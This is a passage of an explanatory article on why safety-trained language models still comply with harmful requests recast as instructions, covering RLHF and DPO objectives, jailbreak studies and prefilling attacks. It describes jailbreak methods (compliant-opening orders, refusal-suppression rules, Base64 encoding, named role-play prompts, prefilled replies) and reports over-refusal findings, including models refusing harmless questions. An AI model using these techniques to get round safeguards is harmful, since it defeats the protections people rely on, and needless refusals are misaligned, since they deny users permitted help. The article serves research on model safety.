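# Why Safety-Trained Language Models Still Obey Harmful Requests Recast as Instructions

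## How a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies turn these networks into chat assistants by training them further to do what users ask and to decline to help with harm. These two aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. A model that refuses a plainly worded request will sometimes comply when the request is reworded, often to look more like a task to carry out. A prompt altered to get help that the model would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak.

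*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early systematic study of such prompts, used a mild example that can illustrate every stage of the process: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, both refused the plain question but answered altered versions of it.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text. Such a model may answer the stop-sign question, or it may continue with more questions about road signs, as a web page might. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 an instruction in French to write a story about a time-travelling frog, and it wrote three more story assignments instead. Newer base models have seen more instructions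 during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models with published training data from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a middle phase of text prediction because doing so improved every group of base-model test scores it tracked.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts, pair each with the reply they want, and adjust the network to make that reply more probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for their project and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The project's models, called InstructGPT, were forerunners of today's assistants.

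Developers add safety data to the training examples by pairing harmful requests with refusals or safe replies. The stop-sign question followed by a polite refusal is one more example of a prompt and a good answer, and the training step treats it exactly as it treats a recipe or a summary. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of safety data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model from that year, on general instructions with no safety data and read its first 50 replies to malicious instructions; 44 were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones made replies substantially less harmful. With 2,000 safety examples, the model mishandled more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded alarming, like "how do I kill weeds". Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and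 it limits how much refusal developers can train in practice.

Safety data remain a small share of current recipes. In the mix for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, safety supplies 110,295 of about 2.15 million SFT prompts, or 5%, and about 10% of the prompts in the next stage. The wording of prompts also matters. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) classified the final sentence of each English prompt in three open post-training collections and found that 59% to 87% were imperatives, depending on the collection and the stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) warns that safety data pair short task requests almost only with refusals unless developers add harmless one-sentence tasks that begin with words like "Write" or "Explain". Without those tasks, a model could learn to refuse requests based on their form.

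### Learning from comparisons

Writing example answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two replies is better. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had contractors rank four to nine replies to each prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the replies' scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

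A reward model learns about harm from the comparisons its labellers make. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when training InstructGPT, and wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause real harm. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Some crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* replaced the human labels for harmlessness with feedback from an AI model.

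Helpfulness and harmlessness labels can disagree about the same pair of replies. If one reply refuses the stop-sign request and the other gives a clear list of tools, the list is more helpful but the refusal is more harmless. *Safe RLHF* (2023) works through a similar case with a much nastier question. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting the other, but that a model trained on both datasets learned to favour help in ordinary cases and polite refusal in harmful ones.

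### One objective for help and refusal

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard RLHF objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *D* is the collection of training prompts, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives reply *y* to prompt *x*. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, first over the model's own replies and then over prompts. π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when they are identical. The positive number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized.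 The penalty keeps the model's replies to the kinds that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

π* is the best possible model under the objective, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all replies to *x* add up to one. The probability of a reply is thus proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes of PPO, the one that InstructGPT used.

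Suppose the reference model would list the tools nine times in ten and refuse one time in ten, and the reward model scores the refusal one point higher. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(2), about 7.4, so the new model refuses about 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the new model refuses more than 99.9% of the time. If the reference model could produce the list of tools, its probability under the new model never reaches zero, however low its score.

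The objective has one reward and no separate term for safety, so a good summary and a well-judged refusal both raise the same number. Whether the objective favors refusing or helping on a prompt *x* depends on the scores and reference probabilities for *x*, and rewording the request changes *x*. The objective does not guarantee that scores learned from familiar wordings carry over to new ones. *Safe RLHF* instead trains two networks, one to score helpfulness and one to score harm, and balances the two scores explicitly.

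Many developers now skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the term *Z*(*x*) cancels. This leaves an ordinary training loss over pairs of replies, which falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the reference model and the rejected reply becomes less so. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same optimum as RLHF under the same model of preferences.

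A safety preference pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* samples several answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself. It keeps the prompt if the samples include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, then uses the refusal as the preferred reply and the unsafe answer as the rejected one. Preference data can also contain safety prompts without being labeled as safety data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an Ai2 preference mix of 378,301 pairs in which no source counts as safety data, although some pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT.

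Recent recipes often end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a "deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) replaces the learned reward model. A program checks, for instance, whether a sum is right or whether a reply kept to a required format, so training directly rewards obedience to instructions about form. In the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, the score on IFBench, which tests such obedience, rose from 34.4 after DPO to 68.1 in the final version. Its safety score also rose, from 65.3 to 83.6, so better instruction-following need not reduce safety on standard tests. Post-training as a whole plainly changes how these models treat harmful requests. For the small Instruct model, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe answers to 39.0% of one benchmark's requests before post-training and 3.9% after.

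### Counting jailbreaks

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful, on-topic reply. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as a recipe for bath bombs in reply to a question about bombs. They did not score accuracy or usefulness, so a model that names the wrong saw for cutting down a stop sign still counts as jailbroken.

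Some studies try each prompt several times and count it as a success if any try works. Klerings and colleagues allow ten tries, while Wei and colleagues ran their main tests with the randomness in the model's replies turned off. A prompt that works 5% of the time on each independent try will work at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, so a success rate of 40% in one study and 5% in another may describe equally robust models.

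Measured refusal rates also depend on how replies are judged. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", which can miss refusals worded differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked a keyword detector against WildGuard, a classifier trained to judge refusal from the meaning of a reply. Klerings and colleagues also used WildGuard and compared it with human labels on 120 replies. The two agreed on 91.7%, and in nine of the ten disagreements WildGuard labelled a reply a refusal where the human labelled it compliance, so its errors mostly lower the measured attack success rate. A judge can also overestimate harm. Bianchi and colleagues trained their own harmfulness scorer only on hostile conversations, and it gave high harm scores to replies to ordinary, harmless instructions.

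### What it means to recast a request as an instruction

Recasting a request as an instruction can mean any of three largely unrelated changes. One changes only the grammar. For example, "Tell me what tools I need to cut down a stop sign" turns a question into an imperative but requests the same information. To isolate grammar, Klerings and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and 100 similar-looking harmless ones, all imperatives, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms with the same intent.

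Another change is to ask for a finished product instead of an opinion. For example, "Is it ever acceptable to cut down a stop sign?" becomes "Write a leaflet urging people to cut down stop signs." Bianchi and colleagues built similar pairs, comparing questions that began "Do you think that" with instructions to write the objectionable thing. The product may be more harmful than the opinion however the request is worded, so a higher rate of harmful replies to instructions could come entirely from what the user asked for, not from the command form.

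Rewording a question as an instruction often changes both the grammar and the kind of text requested. When Bianchi and colleagues turned questions into instructions for their training data, a question about breaking into a house became a request to write a step-by-step guide. The stop-sign question would become "Write a step-by-step guide to cutting down a stop sign". If a model treated the two versions differently, it might be responding to the imperative, to the request for a guide, or to both.

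A user can also leave the request unchanged, such as the stop-sign question, and add form instructions, which govern how the model answers. Wei and colleagues tested two main types: an order to begin the reply with a set phrase that sounds willing, and a list of rules against apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals. Such a list can also resemble rules the model ought to obey.

### Three explanations

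One explanation is that a model's tendency to follow instructions overrides its tendency to refuse. Training rewards both, and a prompt can make them conflict, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

Another explanation is that safety training teaches only a shallow habit of refusing, which depends on familiar wordings or mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. This is called shallow safety alignment. A prompt that changes the wording or dictates how the reply begins then bypasses the refusal.

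Another possibility is that the model detects the harm in the recast request but does not refuse. Its activations would still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but activity along the refusal direction, the internal signal that largely determines whether the model refuses, would be too weak to stop it complying.

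## The view that instruction-following overrides refusal

Wei and colleagues set out this view in July 2023. They describe a failure mode called competing objectives, in which safety conflicts with text prediction as well as instruction-following. A user can write a prompt that forces the model either to give a harmful answer or to produce a reply that its other training strongly disfavours.

They also proposed a second failure mode, mismatched generalization. A base model learns from far more kinds of text than safety data contain, so the finished assistant can follow instructions in forms it never learned to refuse. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to read and answer the encoded stop-sign question, but its safety data probably contained no such unnatural text.

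The two failure modes need different fixes. Developers can close a gap in coverage by adding safety data of the missing kind. That would not resolve a conflict between objectives, because developers want both. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and datasets would not remove competing objectives, since the conflict results from what training optimizes.

### How a form instruction defeats a refusal

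Suppose a user asks the stop-sign question and tells the model to begin its answer with a specific, cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself. People often ask assistants to open a letter with a certain greeting, and training penalizes refusing such requests, so the model writes the phrase.

It then has to continue. The probability of the whole reply is a product over its tokens:

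$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi\big(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and each factor depends on everything already written. In the base model's training text, a cheerful agreement is usually followed by what was promised and very rarely by a refusal. Once such a phrase is in place, pretraining therefore favours answering.

When a model follows rules against apologies, disclaimers and common refusal words, it is less likely to produce the tokens that normally start a refusal and more likely to start answering the request. Once it has started, it is much more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Style rules unrelated to refusal can have the same effect. For example, a ban on long words makes it hard to produce the kind of refusal typical of 2023 chatbots, which was formal and rather wordy.

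### The conflict in numbers

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how these pressures combine. If all refusals count as one reply and all harmful answers as another, the odds of refusing are

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{refuse})}{\pi^{*}(\text{comply})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{comply})}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{comply}}}{\beta}\right)$$

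As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference model is 9 times as likely to comply as to refuse, the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher, and β is 0.5. The exponential is then exp(2/0.5), or about 55. Dividing this by 9 gives odds of about 6 to 1 for refusing, so the trained model refuses about 86% of the time.

Now the user adds a form instruction. A refusal that ignores it loses some of the reward for obedience, and a harmful answer that follows it gains some. Suppose this shrinks the reward gap from 2 points to 0.5. The required opening also makes refusals rarer under the reference model, which now favours complying by 30 to 1. The exponential falls to exp(1), about 2.7, and the model refuses only about 8% of the time. The smaller gap alone would have cut refusals to 23%, and the shifted odds alone only to 65%, so in this example the change in reward causes most of the drop.

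That balance depends on β. The model refuses less than half the time when the reward gap is smaller than β times the natural logarithm of the reference odds for complying. At odds of 30 to 1, this threshold is 1.7 points when β is 0.5 but only 0.34 points when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, the model with the shrunken gap would still refuse 83% of the time. When β is small, the reference model's preference for complying has little effect, so an attack has to make complying earn more reward than refusing.

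Wei and colleagues point to this kind of trade-off in the objective for InstructGPT, the forerunner of GPT-4. The objective penalized the model for moving away from a reference model and rewarded it for continuing to predict ordinary web text well. Wei and colleagues describe the reference as the base model, but Ouyang and colleagues used the model after supervised fine-tuning, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.02. The web-text term fits the argument better because it pulls the assistant back towards plain text prediction. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF alone had lowered scores on several public language benchmarks.

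The formula describes the best model for prompts that training covers, which limits what we can conclude from it. If labellers had compared a refusal with a harmful answer on a prompt that included the form instruction, they might well have preferred the refusal by as much as before, and the gap would not have shrunk. The gap may shrink because nobody made that comparison and the model generalized from ordinary requests about format. In that case, the failure is also one of coverage, and the two failure modes are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

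### What the 2023 experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that left the request unchanged. Their curated set of 32 harmful prompts combined all 16 from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report with 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming of its own models. They also used a held-out set of 317 prompts written by GPT-4. They dropped any prompt from this second set that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak, and did not look at the set until they had collected the data. They labelled about 5,500 replies by hand.

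The table gives the percentage of the 32 curated prompts that got a harmful, on-topic reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo was OpenAI's smaller and weaker model.

| Change to the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Order to open with a compliant phrase | 28 | 22 | 0 |
| Order to open with a neutral greeting | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Rules that discourage refusal | 28 | 25 | 16 |
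| The same rules inverted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Style rules, including a ban on long words | 69 | 22 | 25 |
| Base64 encoding | 3 | 34 | 38 |
| Compliant opening, rules against refusal and Base64 | 0 | 56 | 66 |
| Strongest combination | 3 | 94 | 81 |

The neutral greeting and the inverted rules are ablations, versions of an attack with the supposedly active part removed. The greeting is also an instruction about how to begin, but a refusal can naturally follow "Hello". It achieved little, so an added instruction has to make refusing awkward to break refusal, and merely giving the model something extra to obey is not enough. The inverted rules covered the same points as the originals but invited the model to apologize or add a disclaimer, and no model gave a harmful answer under them.

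These percentages come from only 32 prompts, so the underlying counts are small. For the opening phrase on GPT-4, the counts are seven prompts against two, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.15 by Fisher's exact test, treating the two conditions as independent samples). For the rules, they are eight against none (*p* ≈ 0.005). The GPT-3.5 counts for the opening phrase, nine against one, provide some further evidence of a difference. Claude v1.3 provides no evidence either way, because neither opening worked on it.

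The 94% figure is the one most often associated with this kind of attack, and it held up on the 317 new prompts, at 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. But it is poor evidence for instruction-following in particular, because the strongest combination combines form instructions with Base64 encoding and a request for the kind of content found on a certain website, both of which Wei and colleagues class under mismatched generalization. As a rough check on the simpler mixture in the table, if its three ingredients worked independently on GPT-4, at 22%, 25% and 34%, at least one would succeed on about 61% of prompts. The mixture succeeded on 56%. The same calculation for Claude gives 48%, but the mixture succeeded on 66%. The ingredients may therefore reinforce one another in Claude, but there is no sign of this in GPT-4.

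Reading replies by hand was important for this kind of attack because a rule that forbids apologies also removes the phrases that automatic detectors search for, so a detector could count a refusal as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found large errors in such detectors on three open models. Attacks that used languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to a language model that graded the replies for harmful content.

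The experiments also do not show the mechanism directly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish these models' training data or weights, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

### Better instruction-following, more harmful text

If the drive to follow instructions is what overrides safety, then strengthening that drive should make a model more harmful when a user asks for harm. The project that produced InstructGPT contains an early test. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models 5,000 openings of sentences, many of them already offensive, and measured the toxicity of the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic scorer that runs from 0 to 1. In one condition they gave no instruction. In the others they told the model to continue politely and respectfully, or to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the mean scores for the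 largest models, with 175 billion parameters:

| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

GPT-3's toxicity scores differed by only about 0.05 between the respectful and offensive instructions, while InstructGPT's differed by about 0.20. Supervised fine-tuning had not widened the gap. RLHF had made the model better at following both instructions, but without an instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3. Under the offensive instruction, the 6-billion-parameter model scored higher still, at 0.512, while the smallest scored only 0.263, so the effect needs some capability but does not grow steadily with size.

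This is good evidence that training a model to follow instructions can increase the harm it does on request. It is weaker evidence that instruction-following overrides refusal, because training that prioritized helpfulness had already left the model with little tendency to refuse.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make a better test, since OpenAI had trained both to decline offensive requests. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave them sentence openings from the same collection under two system prompts, which are messages a chatbot's operator sets before the user's first turn. The benign prompt described a helpful assistant. The adversarial one added that the model need not obey OpenAI's content policy and should preferably be rude and toxic, and the user's message repeated this. They drew 25 continuations of each opening, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged those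 scores across openings.

On harmless openings with the benign system prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had toxicity scores of 0.13 and 0.11. With the adversarial system prompt, their scores rose to 0.76 and 0.91, far above the 0.43 that GPT-3, which had no assistant or safety training, had scored on the same openings. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 with the adversarial prompt because it follows instructions more precisely.

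They then compared 33 system prompts. On average, direct instructions produced more toxicity than role play, disguising the task, or asking the model to respond as a computer program. The three most effective prompts all explicitly told the model to add swear words. The most effective was a role-play prompt that combined direct instructions with a third character, Adam, and Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the character helped to get round the content policy. The results still fit poorly with the view that jailbreaks are mainly trickery, since even this prompt contained an open order for toxic language.

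Toxic language may be a special case, however, because a swear word is a matter of style as well as a harm, and an order to add one is close to an ordinary style instruction. Wei and colleagues also tried an adversarial system prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using their own set of harmful requests. It succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 53% on GPT-4, the reverse of the *DecodingTrust* ranking. Their prompt assigned the model an evil character, while the *DecodingTrust* prompt gave direct permission and direct orders. Either the type of harm or the type of prompt could explain the reversal, but the claim that the better instruction-follower is easier to misuse does not hold in both studies.

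### Forcing an answer

Instructions about the form of an answer also reduce refusals of harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied over-refusal in 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks were classification jobs, such as rating how offensive a text is, and most prompts asked the model to judge as a certain kind of person would, for instance a Muslim or a disabled person. Each task came in three formats: one left the form of the answer open, another asked for the label only, and the third also required the model to pick one of the options.

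Models tended to refuse more when the format was open. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the open prompts, Qwen1.5 32B 52% and Gemma 2 9B 40%. Averaged over all formats, the same models refused only 23%, 17% and 13%. If each format supplied a third of the prompts, as intended, then nearly all refusals by the Qwen and Gemma models came from the open format, and these models almost never refused when a short instruction specified the form of the answer.

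The two Llama 2 models were exceptions, refusing more often when the prompt required a label. The 7B version refused 61% of open prompts but 77% of prompts overall, and the 13B version refused 74% and 87%. Both also refused far more often than the other models in the study. Across all 16 models, the prompt format mattered less than the model, the task, and whose judgement the prompt requested.

This is at most suggestive evidence for the override view. The refusals were mistakes, and a model asked for only a label has no room to hedge as it might when answering an open question. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of a reply, so they would have counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "I cannot" and then gave a label. The result does support the first step in Wei and colleagues' argument, that an innocuous instruction about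 form can determine whether a model refuses, even though it gives the model no new information about whether the request is acceptable.

### Role play and targeted training

Evidence from 2023 on role-play jailbreaks goes against a simple version of the view. Wei and colleagues took four popular jailbreaks from a public website. Each gave the model a character to play, detailed instructions for how the character speaks, and a set opening for its replies. If the simple version were right, these jailbreaks should work best on a model that follows instructions well.

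| Role-play jailbreak | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AIM" | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| "Dev Mode with Rant" | 97 | 50 | 9 |
| "Dev Mode v2" | 78 | 53 | 0 |
| "Evil Confidant" | 66 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5, the weaker instruction-follower, gave in to every one of them more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's additional safety training could explain the difference, since OpenAI reported that it responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But the same problem affects comparisons that favour the view, including the one in *DecodingTrust*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in too many ways for either result to isolate the effect of instruction-following.

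The results for Claude v1.3 are harder to reconcile with this view. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically to refuse harmful role play, and they write that every role-play attack on it failed, although their table records three successes in 32 for one of the four attacks. If safety data could not settle the conflict between obedience and safety, targeted training should not have worked so well. In terms of the formula, Anthropic could have widened the reward gap on prompts of this type until no instruction could close it.

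The improvement was narrow and came with unnecessary refusals. Under two of the four role-play prompts, Claude also refused a harmless control question whose answer was "unicorn". Other methods still worked, and for each of the 32 curated prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks tried on Claude succeeded. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that targeted training is insufficient. We would also expect this result if each type of conflict needs its own training examples.

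Some differences between models may be due to chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports on 150 models of a billion parameters each, built from 25 mixtures of training data. Each mixture was used in three pretraining runs with different random seeds, and each resulting base model was safety-trained in two separate runs of the same procedure. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared a mixture and came from different pretraining runs. Larger models may be more consistent, but if chance in pretraining can change which attack works best, a ranking of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one type of prompt is weak evidence about either failure mode.

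### Newer tests of the link

If this view is right, models that follow instructions better should be easier to jailbreak with prompts made of instructions. In the largest direct test so far, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) ran 12 kinds of jailbreak on 59 small open models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They also scored each model on IFEval, which tests whether replies obey checkable instructions such as a length limit.

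Averaged over all the attacks, the success rate barely changed with model size (rank correlation +0.11, not significant). But larger models were clearly more vulnerable to AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks that wrap the request in long, readable instructions (correlations of +0.44 and +0.50). Wang, He and colleagues attribute this to instruction-following and reasoning, which both improved with size in their tests.

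The SmolLM2 models illustrate the pattern. AutoDAN succeeded on 0% of 70 harmful questions with the smallest of the three models, 34% with the middle one and 61% with the largest. Without any attack, the rates for the same questions were 47%, 53% and 44%. So the largest model was no more likely to answer a plain harmful question, but AutoDAN's instructions were much more likely to make it answer one. The pattern is less consistent in other families. In Qwen3, SimpleAdaptive's success rate rose from 41% with the smallest model to 96% with a 14B version tested for comparison, while AutoDAN's fell from 49% to 10%.

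The same team also found that the model families that best resisted complex attacks gave the least relevant replies to them, apparently because they had not understood the prompts. GPT-3.5 behaved the same way in 2023, when 97% of its replies to the strongest combined attack were neither refusals nor on-topic answers. This kind of safety disappears as models improve. The part of the correlation with size that it produces doesn't help decide which explanation of jailbreaks is right, because under any of them a model has to understand an elaborate instruction before the instruction can override anything.

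Studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing for someone else, have mixed results. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested models fine-tuned for a single task to limit their general tendency to follow instructions. Attacks succeeded up to 90% less often on these models than on GPT-3.5, and the ones that wrote better text were more susceptible. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, found no consistent trend with capability or release date. Its attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. An injected instruction need not ask for anything a model has learned to refuse, so these results are more about whether models obey the wrong person than whether they obey harmful requests.

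Comparing a model with itself avoids many of these problems. The Olmo 3 reasoning model described earlier got better at following instructions about form and safer on standard tests over the same stretch of training, so the two can improve together when developers train for both. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens when training covers only one. They briefly fine-tuned each of seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,600 harmless examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Some datasets contained general instructions with answers, while others covered one narrow task, either school mathematics problems or medical exam questions.

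Training on general instructions weakened refusal, while training on narrow tasks mostly did not. After training on Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 fine-tuned models, with a median rise of 22 points. Two other instruction datasets, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, had the same effect in 18 and 15 of 21 runs, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused a request for help robbing a bank, answered it after training on Alpaca, and still refused it after the same amount of training on mathematics. The one exception among the narrow-task runs was OLMo 2 13B, where training on mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

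Fine-tuning on Alpaca comes closest to testing the override view's central claim, because a little more training in following instructions, with no harmful content, weakens refusal. The absence of refusals from the new data cannot fully explain this, since the mathematics problems contained none either and did not have the same effect. But the datasets differ in more than how much they train obedience. Answers to general instructions usually go straight to the content, in lists and paragraphs much like those of a harmful answer, while solutions to mathematics problems look different. Training on Alpaca may strengthen the model's tendency to obey, or it may only replace a habit of opening certain replies with a refusal.

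## The view that safety training teaches only a shallow habit of refusing

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and Cao and colleagues later found the same with Alpaca. Perhaps those refusals were shallow to begin with. Researchers use "shallow" in two senses. In the first, safety training changes only the first few tokens of a reply, and after those tokens the model behaves much like its base model. In the second, refusal depends on surface cues in the prompt, such as the word "kill" or a familiar phrase, more than on what the user wants.

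A model could have either fault without the other. It could judge requests by their meaning but stop refusing once its reply has begun to comply, or it could keep refusing throughout its reply but only when the prompt contains an alarming word.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) named the first sense and provided much of the evidence for it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, using prompts from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

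The chat models usually began their refusals with the same few words. The Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the prompts, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' replies with openings like these, a technique called prefilling, and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

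| Opening written into the reply | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These base models had no safety training, yet a prefilled refusal of five words made them look almost as safe as the chat models, which scored 0% and 2.1% with no prefilled opening. A refusal is rarely followed by the refused content, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text prediction. Developers could therefore make a model pass standard safety tests by changing only the probabilities of its opening words.

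To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far each chat model had moved from its base model at each position *k* in a reply:

$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here *x* is a harmful request and *y* is a harmful answer to it, generated by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position, the chat model and the base model are both given the request and the answer so far, and *D*ₖ measures how much their predictions for the next token differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model would.

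Prefilling the chat model is a more direct test than KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ but not which of them is safer. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful replies without a prefill. It gave harmful replies to 42.1% of the requests when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and to 57.0% when the first 40 were.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer open models have not obviously improved. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues ran a prefilling attack on four chat models. It succeeded 23.0% of the time on Llama 2 7B, 90.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, 85.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 96.1% on Qwen 3 8B. Prefilling requires control over the text of the reply. Anyone running an open model has that control, but an ordinary chat user can usually only tell the model how to begin.

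### Training a model to recover

If the weakness comes from training that never reaches past the opening, then training further into the reply should reduce it. Qi and colleagues built 256 triples, each with a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to produce the refusal after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer. The result reads oddly, since a reply might start on step one of a dangerous procedure and then break off to decline. They minimized

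$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big]$$

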